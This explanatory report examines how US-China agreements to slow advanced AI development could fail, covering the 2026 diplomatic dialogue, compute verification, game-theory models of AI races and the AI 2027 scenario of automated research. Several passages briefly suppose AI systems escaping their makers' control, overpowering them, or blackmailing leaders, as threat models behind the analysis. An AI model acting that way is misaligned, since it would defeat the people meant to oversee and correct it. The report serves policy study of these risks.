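# How international agreements on advanced AI between great powers could fail: races, unilateral slowdowns, secret stockpiles and halts

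## What an agreement would have to do, and where diplomacy stands

An international agreement on advanced AI would commit governments to slow, limit or stop the development of AI systems that outperform human experts. No such agreement exists. In 2026 the United States and China began an official dialogue on the risks of AI and promised each other a channel for reporting serious incidents, but neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may build. Researchers outside government have proposed binding agreements that go much further, and these proposals show fairly clearly what the parties would have to do and therefore where an agreement could fail.

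### Superintelligence and the hardware behind it

Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. That work includes designing further AI, which is why many people in the field worry about speed. Today, people at AI companies think of improvements, write code and run experiments, with growing help from their own models. If AI systems did most of this research, each improved system would help build its successor, and a company could set thousands of copies to work at once. Researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid acceleration that might result, but they disagree about how rapid it would be.

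All of this depends on compute, the computing power available for training and running AI. How much compute a country has depends mainly on the number and quality of its chips. Compute interests diplomats because it is the part of AI development that inspectors can physically count. A new training method can be emailed abroad, but advanced chips come from a handful of factories and sit in warehouse-sized buildings that draw as much electricity as a town.

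Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic developers commonly use for training. Nvidia's later B200 performs a little over twice as many, so 100,000 B200s count as about 230,000 H100-equivalents.

The unit lets an analyst estimate how long a training run would take on a given stock of chips. If the chips spend 40% of their capacity on useful work, which is reasonable for a large run, each H100-equivalent contributes 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations then needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, which takes 29 days with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a little over three months with 30,000. A government that knows how many chips its rival has and how efficient the rival's methods are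 can therefore estimate how soon the rival could finish a forbidden run.

### Why the United States and China

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable models. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is also American, though most of its chips are made in Taiwan. China has the only other group of developers close to the frontier, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and a domestic chip industry led by Huawei. A treaty that left out either country would leave much of the world's frontier work unrestricted. Other states matter mostly as suppliers of chips and machinery or as hosts for data centres, but an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the work that a treaty would need to restrict.

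The two countries have unequal hardware, and American policy aims to keep it that way. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so on raw arithmetic it counts as one H100-equivalent, less than half a B200. Bessent added that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while their country tried to build its own chips, and guessed that China was "probably many years behind" in doing so. He was defending his government's export controls and offered no measurement to support this impression.

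A treaty that limits compute has to cover both the chips China imports and those it makes. The United States has records of licensed imports but not of chips from Chinese factories, so the more China supplies itself, the less Washington can learn from its own records. Rented computing complicates the count further, because a company in one country can use a chip in another, and negotiators would have to decide which country's total includes it. Four days before Bessent spoke, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on advanced chips to cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

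The gap in models is much narrower. The lead, meaning how far the follower is behind the most advanced country, is a matter of months. It stays short partly because ideas, methods and finished models flow from the leader to the follower, a process called diffusion. The US government treats the lead as a security asset, and Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A mutual slowdown can therefore look like a concession by the side that is ahead, even if it would make both sides safer.

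### Five courses, two of them agreements

Much of the recent debate is about *AI 2040*, a long scenario subtitled "Plan A" that the AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published in July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, as Rodriguez and Cox recount in their introduction to an interview about the new one. Plan A describes what the group thinks should happen instead. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, though one it finds plausible enough to aim for, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list. Plan A is therefore not evidence that a deal is likely, but it works one out in enough detail for critics to attack.

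The letter A sets the plan apart from four other courses that the leading powers might take.

| Course | What happens | Is there an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China slow down together, and each verifies that the other complies | Yes |
| B | A country sabotages its rivals' AI projects | No |
| C | The leader slows down alone and spends its lead on safety work | No |
| D | Countries and companies race | No |
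| S | Governments shut frontier development down | Yes |

Plans A and S are agreements, while Plans B, C and D are what happens without one. Under Plan A, companies keep building more capable systems at a supervised pace. Plan S is an agreed worldwide halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, and researchers have already drafted a treaty text for it. Plans B, C and D can overlap or lead to one another. A country can race and sabotage at the same time, and a company that slows down alone may well start racing again once a competitor catches up.

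In the scenario, the two governments make their deal in 2029. AI progress continues under its terms until 2035, when systems reach the level of top human experts and the parties pause. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project writes that it would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by Washington and Beijing. Rodriguez and Cox describe the core of the bargain as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade. During that decade, researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, while governments spread the power of the technology widely and keep the process reversible. Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to stretch development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

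Even with the slowdown, world output in the scenario's economic model grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's page. That is roughly 70% a year. The parties would have to restrain the world's most valuable technology while it was making both of them rich at a rate no economy has ever sustained.

The timing is also demanding. The deal comes one year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, so a year's delay would make it too late. The terms then have to hold for eleven years, through at least the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036.

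In those years, the parties would need a rule that refers to something observable. Inspectors can count chips, read power meters and test finished models, but no instrument detects a runaway intelligence explosion, which is why so many proposals focus on compute. The parties would also need verification, meaning the inspections, records and technical measures that each uses to check that the others comply. Inspectors would have to find violations early enough for the discovery to be useful. If they find a secret data centre a month after its owners have got what they wanted from it, the treaty has failed.

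The rule cannot stay fixed for eleven years. As methods improve, developers get more capability from the same number of chips, so a limit that was strict in 2029 may be lax by 2034. Somebody needs the authority to tighten it, and both governments must keep accepting that authority.

The AI Futures Project has an answer of some sort to most of these technical demands. One reader, commenting on the project's announcement, raised a political objection that is harder to resolve by technical means. The commenter argued that the scenario has political leaders thinking like the AI safety community by 2028, seeing a race to superintelligence that they cannot separate from relations with China. Most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, and a leader who does not expect superintelligence has no reason to seek the deal. The commenter also doubted that a government which did expect superintelligence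 would leave it in private hands, and complained that the scenario never considers a state takeover of the AI companies. The events of 2026 provide evidence both for and against the first half of this objection.

### The dialogue of 2026

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed at their May summit to start talks on AI, the first under the Trump administration according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials met in September, and a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) said this first session was part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. So the two governments took up AI as an item in a trade negotiation, with the US Treasury secretary as its main American advocate.

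Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. During the visit, Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The visit nonetheless produced commitments to hold a regular dialogue between the governments on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents.

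The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, including ordinary chatbots. The difference is mostly cosmetic, but using "super intelligence" for all AI leaves the official vocabulary without a separate term for AI far beyond human ability, which a treaty on such systems would need.

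The incident channel drew comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. These questions were still open on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent did say that the two sides would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

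Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and there are three accounts of what they said about AI. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but in one interview he applied this first to "any military decisions" and then to the launch of a "major military operation". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It says Xi urged both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to keep the technology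 under human control.

The presidents talked about AI, but neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's describes a separate session of the dialogue, and it is unclear whether the governments count the summit as the exchange promised for November. Neither account mentions any limit on training models or on the size of data centres, or any provision for inspections. Trump and Xi will have another chance to discuss AI in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

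This diplomacy is worth taking seriously even though it binds nobody. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but they did not agree on treaty limits for strategic weapons until 1972. Plan A allows three years from the first dialogue to a verified deal, and what it has to verify is much harder to see than a missile silo.

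### Four kinds of failure

Governments may fail to reach an agreement at all, either because they never want one or because they can't settle its terms before an intelligence explosion. The world is then left with sabotage, a unilateral slowdown or a race. By this standard, diplomacy in 2026 has neither succeeded nor failed, since nobody has yet proposed a limit to the other side.

Once a deal is in force, a party can cheat, for example by hiding chips and using them for a covert AI project while its declared data centres pass every inspection. How much this matters depends on how many chips it has hidden, how quickly it can use them to build better AI, and how soon the others notice.

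A deal can also fail when every party complies with it. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, smaller and smaller projects can develop the capability that the negotiators meant to prevent. Better inspections would not help, since there is no violation to find. The parties have to revise the limits before advances in technology make them ineffective.

Finally, the parties can fall out, perhaps over something unrelated to AI. A new government may repudiate an agreement its predecessor signed, or a crisis over Taiwan may end all cooperation. These causes can also lead to one another, as when a false suspicion of cheating starts the quarrel that ends the treaty. Trade is the most immediate danger to today's dialogue. The AI talks began as one item on the trade negotiators' agenda. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that the new American chip curbs,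 an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington could strain the détente.

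## Why states might race even when both fear the result

Two governments can both believe that a race to superintelligence might end in disaster and still race, even if neither is reckless. If each expects the other to go ahead, stopping alone can look like the worst choice, because the rival gains the advantage and the danger remains. Researchers disagree about whether Washington and Beijing are in this position. If they are, each would want to break an agreement as soon as it was signed. Otherwise, each might willingly keep one if it could see the other doing the same.

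The usual tool for analyzing such races is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player best whatever the other player does. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither player can get a better result by switching alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody, and some games have more than one.

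### A worked example

In a simple model with illustrative numbers, two equally capable countries must each choose to race or pause. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5. If only one races, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either or both race, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, such as an AI system that its makers can no longer control, which reduces each country's payoff by C.

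If its rival pauses, a country that also pauses gets 0.5. If it races instead, it has an 85% chance of the prize, worth 1, and a 15% chance of the catastrophe, worth −C, for an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing has the higher expected value as long as C is below 0.35/0.15, or about 2.33.

If the rival races, the 15% risk of catastrophe already exists, and in this version of the game a second racer does not add to it. By racing too, a state turns certain defeat into an even chance of victory if catastrophe is avoided. This raises its expected payoff by 0.425, however bad the catastrophe would be.

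| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 4 | Payoff if C = 4 and a second racer doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pause | Race | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Race | Race | 0.275 | −0.175 | −0.85 |

When C is 1, racing is the dominant strategy, but if both countries race, each gets 0.275 when it could have had 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. In the usual version, each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if neither had.

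When C is 4, a country whose rival pauses would rather pause too. Both pausing is now an equilibrium, but so is both racing, since neither country wants to pause alone. This is known as a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or a coordination game. At C = 4, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to pause, and at C = 10 a likelihood of 27% is enough. When C is just above the threshold of 2.33, the country needs to be nearly certain that its rival will pause. So inspectors do not have to be infallible, but how good they must be depends on how bad the leaders think a catastrophe would be.

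The calculation so far assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each racer adds 15 percentage points of risk, so that two create a 30% chance of catastrophe. If the rival is racing, then racing yields 0.35 − 0.3C and pausing yields −0.15C. The threshold is again 2.33, because joining the race adds 0.35 to the expected prize and 15 points to the risk whether or not the rival is racing. Above that threshold, pausing is best whatever the rival does. A government that fears two reckless projects more than one therefore has a reason to stay out even after its rival has started.

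Which version fits depends partly on whether the first superintelligence would prevent a second. If it would, only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser can still go on to build a dangerous system, it adds a separate risk.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the choice of whether to accelerate to one comparison. Let A be the value of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most economic and military tasks. Let B be the value of coming second, and x the chance that a country at normal speed still beats a rival that accelerates. If the rival accelerates, accelerating too raises a country's chance of winning from x to 0.5, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the shared harm from the added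 risk, and in a coordination game if it is smaller.

Governments make this choice again every year, and repetition can support cooperation, since each side can punish cheating by racing later. But that threat works only while there are later rounds, so Abraham and colleagues give AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round and let the countries collect returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Take A = 1, B = 0, x = 0.2 and a shared cost of 0.1. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, and each country sticks to one strategy throughout, mutual restraint holds when going slowly earns at least 0.022 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the margin has to be at least 0.2, so restraint is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive soon. The margin may not even be positive, since AI companies make money by releasing better models sooner.

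### More rivals, and rivals who can see each other

Countries can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 in a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

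Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety slightly gains some chance of beating the others, but endangers the prize in the one case out of n where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), where μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding who wins, and e is how much a team minds a rival winning. With more rivals, each team is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose by reducing safety and reduces it further.

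With enmity at its maximum of 1 and μ at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% |
| Everybody's | 52% | 75% |

With two teams, knowledge of capabilities doubles the danger. When everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up, and takes no precautions if the two are tied. But public knowledge is sometimes safer. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when teams know only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, provided capability matters enough, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

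A more recent paper on companies, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the point about the number of competitors. It found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Past a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A government trying to slow down would therefore also have to manage a race among its own companies.

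In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, and uses "decisiveness" to mean how strongly performance determines victory. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, so states stay careful. When it is high, a tiny lead decides the race, and states have good reason to gamble. Rivals may then relax if they learn that they are far apart, or speed up if they learn that they are close. In one of the paper's simulated races, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6.

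The researchers illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. In the satellite race, the Soviet Union really was slightly ahead, as the launch of Sputnik showed everyone, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. The examples are apt, but the researchers chose one for each situation, and the missile case is largely about numbers of weapons rather than skimping on safety.

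American and Chinese developers are only months apart, which puts them in the close case, where public knowledge can make a race worse. Inspections may still help, because both models assume the states have no agreement to enforce and can use information only to decide how hard to race. In a trust game, a country can also use it to learn that its rival has stopped. Inspectors should probably try to confirm compliance without revealing exactly how close each side is to the finish.

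Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, and find that these are more dangerous. In their model, winner and loser share responsibility for a fixed total of safety, so each one's own precautions count for less and each is tempted to leave the job to the other. The worked example, where a dangerous second racer was a reason to pause, differs because the second racer there adds new risk to the existing risk and can avoid doing so by staying out.

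### Four worlds, including one where only the follower races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when stopping would serve a state's own interests. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but their assumptions are open to inspection. Their model has four main variables:

- the capability gap between the leader and the follower
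- the winner's advantage W, from 0 (the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost C of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty σ, which is low when the more capable country almost always wins

A country that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A country that pauses puts safety first but can still win, so pausing is less hopeless than in the worked example. These choices lead to four possible worlds.

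| World | What the leader does | What the follower does | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Races | Races | Rivals are close and C is low |
| Trust | Pauses if the follower does | Pauses if the leader does | C is moderate |
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | C is high |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The gap is wide and C is fairly low |

Under the formulas, for equal rivals with a prize of W = 1 and uncertainty of σ = 0.1, a race is the only stable outcome when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the countries are in the trust world, and above 8.9 both pause regardless. More uncertainty helps by lowering both thresholds, to 0.8 and 2.2 at σ = 0.2, because a country that is unsure whether racing would work has less reason to take the risk. A smaller prize also helps, lowering the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9 when W = 0.7 and σ = 0.1.

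The subversion world is strange because a large lead makes a stable mutual pause harder to reach. A leader with a capability lead of 0.3, twice the boost that a country gets from racing, has a 95% chance of winning if both countries behave alike. It has almost nothing to gain by cutting corners, so it pauses whatever the follower does. The follower has only a 5% chance of winning if it pauses too, but racing against a careful leader raises that to 18%, so it races until C reaches about 3.9. Between two equal rivals, a mutual pause is already stable when C is 1.6.

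Other modelling is less alarming about the follower. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. Hostility seems to matter most, because a follower that can tolerate losing can wait for the leader's safer version.

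Today's politics show little sign of the subversion world. The United States is ahead and is not pausing, which suggests that its lead is too small, that its leaders don't think losing control would be very harmful, or that its companies are racing one another. Roussel and colleagues think people increasingly see losing control as harmful. They point to public statements by researchers, opinion polls, and two events in 2023, the AI summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This evidence is weak, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a poll can show that people worry about extinction without showing how they weigh it against losing to China. News that makes superintelligence look more dangerous may also make winning the race to build it look more valuable.

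### Is racing dominant, or is it a trust dilemma?

Some argue that racing is the dominant choice even for states that recognize the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any government worried enough to want a treaty would also see that a lag of months could become permanent. In a tight race, he argued, breaking out of the agreement would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash, a commentator, added in 2026 that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not carry over to superintelligence. A country can build a nuclear weapon without using it, but he argued that building a superintelligence already amounts to using it, so the loser has no chance to retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

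*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher that quotes both men, contains a reply. If nobody building superintelligence has a value of 0, winning has a value of W and catastrophe is a loss of D, then a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too whenever the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). Ash's 50% threshold is right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

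The value of losing does not appear in this formula, so fear of a Chinese victory is no reason to race if China has stopped. It can be a reason when a country is unsure whether China has stopped. In the worked example with C = 4, suppose that losing is worth −1 instead of 0 and a mutual pause is still worth 0.5. The threshold stays at 2.33, but the confidence a country needs in its rival rises from 63% to 77%. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout therefore still applies, but as an argument about verification and about how fast a race would run once it restarted.

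*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. It argues that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. A rival that expects total defeat may attack before the project is finished. An AI able to overpower the world's armies could also overpower its makers, and the sudden jump in ability needed for a decisive lead would make it hardest to control. Even a controlled system would give the few people running it power over their own country, threatening the democracy that racing was meant to defend. Both governments should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and each would race only if it expected the other to.

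The paper's numerical example gives each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (The printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two figures, but the text makes the intended values clear.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. On this basis, the paper argues that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

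Katzke and Futerman's argument is good, but it proves less than they suggest. They write that both countries would prefer not to develop superintelligence if there is any "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political breakdown. In the worked example, a 1% risk is enough to stop a lone racer only if the catastrophe costs more than 49 times the prize. Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem by assuming that states want only security. If so, a country has little to win by racing against a rival that has stopped, and a small risk is enough to deter it. But some advocates of racing want more than security. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

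They also concede that racing can be rational. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China would build one if America held back. If Washington considers subjection to China no better than extinction, racing is less risky. This is still a trust dilemma, because Washington would hold back if it thought China was unlikely enough to build one, but the two countries are in the bad equilibrium, where both race.

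When the two governments disagree about the danger, one unconvinced government can also be enough to make both race. Suppose one thinks C is 1, the other thinks it is 4, and a second racer adds no risk. The first will race whatever happens. The second would prefer a mutual pause but knows it will not get one, so it races too. Trump's and Xi's contrasting remarks at the time of the November summit may point to such a disagreement. If they do, better inspections alone would not produce a deal, because the obstacle would be one side's estimate of the danger, not its distrust of the other.

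So racing is the dominant strategy only for a government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or that its harm would not greatly exceed the benefit of winning. For a more frightened government, the race is a trust dilemma, or an even easier problem if a second project would add to the danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create room for cooperation. Game theory can locate the threshold at which racing stops being dominant, but it can't determine which side of it Washington and Beijing are on.

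### Would winning be decisive?

Much of the pressure to race comes from how much the winner could gain. Many advocates of racing expect the winner to have a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to overpower all other actors. The models differ widely in how much of this advantage they give the winner.

| Model | What winning means | What happens after the first success |
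|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | At full enmity, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster | The race is over |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Also as bad as a disaster at full enmity | Only the winner deploys, except in an extension where both affect safety |
| Roussel and colleagues | Anything from no advantage to winner takes all | The race is over |
| Katzke and Futerman | Decisive, for the sake of argument | The winner can dominate everyone, if it keeps control |
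| Abraham and colleagues | Worth more than coming second, which still has a positive value | The loser benefits from the technology as it spreads |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | The winner gains what the loser loses | The first system defeats or prevents all later ones |

The political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed objection in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that to dominate a nuclear power, a country would need either to destroy nearly all the other side's weapons in a first strike or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, with thousands of parts working as planned and no chance to rehearse. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled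 into a harbour. The defender can add decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks, all without advanced AI. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons still protect it from invasion by far richer countries.

Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He also thinks planning against a machine with unlimited powers is pointless, because the only sensible policy would then be to destroy all such research everywhere, including one's own. His argument is persuasive about invasion, but it applies less well to a country that wins by getting rich, taking over markets and outbidding its rival for allies. That kind of victory would be slower, though, and would leave the loser time to respond.

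A decisive lead also requires a sudden jump, because if progress is gradual, the follower can stay roughly level by copying or stealing the leader's work. Abraham and colleagues note that coming second may even be an advantage if the follower learns from the leader's expensive mistakes. In that case, a country might prefer to let its rival go first.

If the prize is smaller than the racers believe, restraint becomes easier, as the lower thresholds at W = 0.7 showed. Fearon's argument favours a pause because it lowers the value of victory without making a loss of control much less frightening. Katzke and Futerman derive much of the danger from the same enormous military power that makes victory valuable, but nuclear deterrence works by threatening cities, and an AI system that has escaped human control has none to lose.

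Governments, however, will act on what they believe the winner would gain. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders expect the technology to do, regardless of what it can do. If a president thinks a rival is a year from neutralising the country's nuclear weapons, hearing that political scientists consider this very difficult will not reassure them.

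## How automated AI research shortens the time to react

The faster AI improves, the less time leaders have to check whether such a fear is justified, and progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do the research themselves. Governments usually need years to negotiate an arms treaty. If automated research fit several years of progress into a few months, the race could be over before diplomats agreed on what to inspect.

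### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), follows such a race almost month by month between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose team at the AI Futures Project later wrote Plan A. He and his co-writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario is fiction, but they put a number on most steps, so readers can see which ones the outcome depends on.

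The main measure is the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI help as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The measure includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, so it rises much more slowly than AI's coding speed.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps human programmers | 1.5 |
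| March 2027 | Does all the coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research, with people giving direction | 10 |
| August 2027 | Matches or beats the best human researchers | 25 |
| September 2027 | Works as 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person | 50 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | |

Coding is automated first because a computer can check whether a program works, which makes it easy to train AI to code. AI takes longer to learn to judge which experiments are worth running, but once coding is automated, OpenBrain can quickly build training exercises for that skill.

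The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from adding chips, and chip factories do not speed up. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster than normal.

When AI speeds up research, a short lead represents much more work than it used to. In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and AI multiplies its pace of algorithmic research by 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain. At OpenBrain's pace, two months of work equals just over four years of algorithmic research by people alone. While the multipliers stay the same, the gap grows every month by another 15 months of human-paced research. Capability may not grow in proportion, since later discoveries are usually harder, but DeepCent cannot close the gap by working normally.

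Information also goes out of date faster. If an intelligence report takes six weeks to reach a president, a rival with a research multiplier of 25 has done nearly three years' worth of research in the meantime. In the scenario, American investigators catch the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain that August, so Beijing can no longer get even old reports from inside the company. Washington also has trouble keeping up with American research. People at OpenBrain need several days to double-check what their AI does in one day, and the company has told few officials what its best models can do.

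### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

A simple equation, of a kind economists use to study research, shows what the story depends on:

g = k × L^a × E^b × S^(−d)

- S is the quality of AI software, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given set of chips, and g is its growth rate.
- L is research labour, human or artificial, allowing for numbers, speed and skill.
- E is the compute available for experiments.
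- The exponents a and b are the strength of the effect that extra labour and extra compute have on the pace of research.
- The exponent d is how quickly discoveries get harder as software improves.
- The constant k sets the units.

When a company's researchers are human, L grows only as fast as it can hire. If they are AIs, better software lets the same chips run more of them, or cleverer ones, so L rises with S. If L rises in proportion to S and the company gets no more chips, the growth rate depends on S^(a − d). Each doubling of software quality then takes less time than the last if a is larger than d, and more time if a is smaller.

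For example, let d be 0.4, and let the first doubling take six months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better.

| Value of a | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.9 months | 4 weeks | 28 months |
| 0.4 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.1 | 7.4 months | 39 months | 15 years |

AI does all the research in each of these cases, but progress accelerates only in the first. Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion, because the extra labour also has to be productive enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the work.

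Acceleration can't continue indefinitely, because software eventually reaches physical limits. In an example from *AI 2027*, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has been halving every year when progress suddenly becomes 100 times faster. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levels off. The burst would last weeks and make training between 32 and about 1,000 times cheaper. A country a few weeks behind could face a very large gap even though its rival's progress was about to stall.

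### The dispute over experiments

Much of the disagreement about a "software-only" explosion, one that needs no extra chips, is about the value of *a*. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute, so adding a million researchers would not help much if they all had to share the same chips.

If experiments that nobody can shorten take up a fifth of a project, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times faster. For OpenBrain to reach a multiplier of 50, such experiments could take up no more than 2% of a project.

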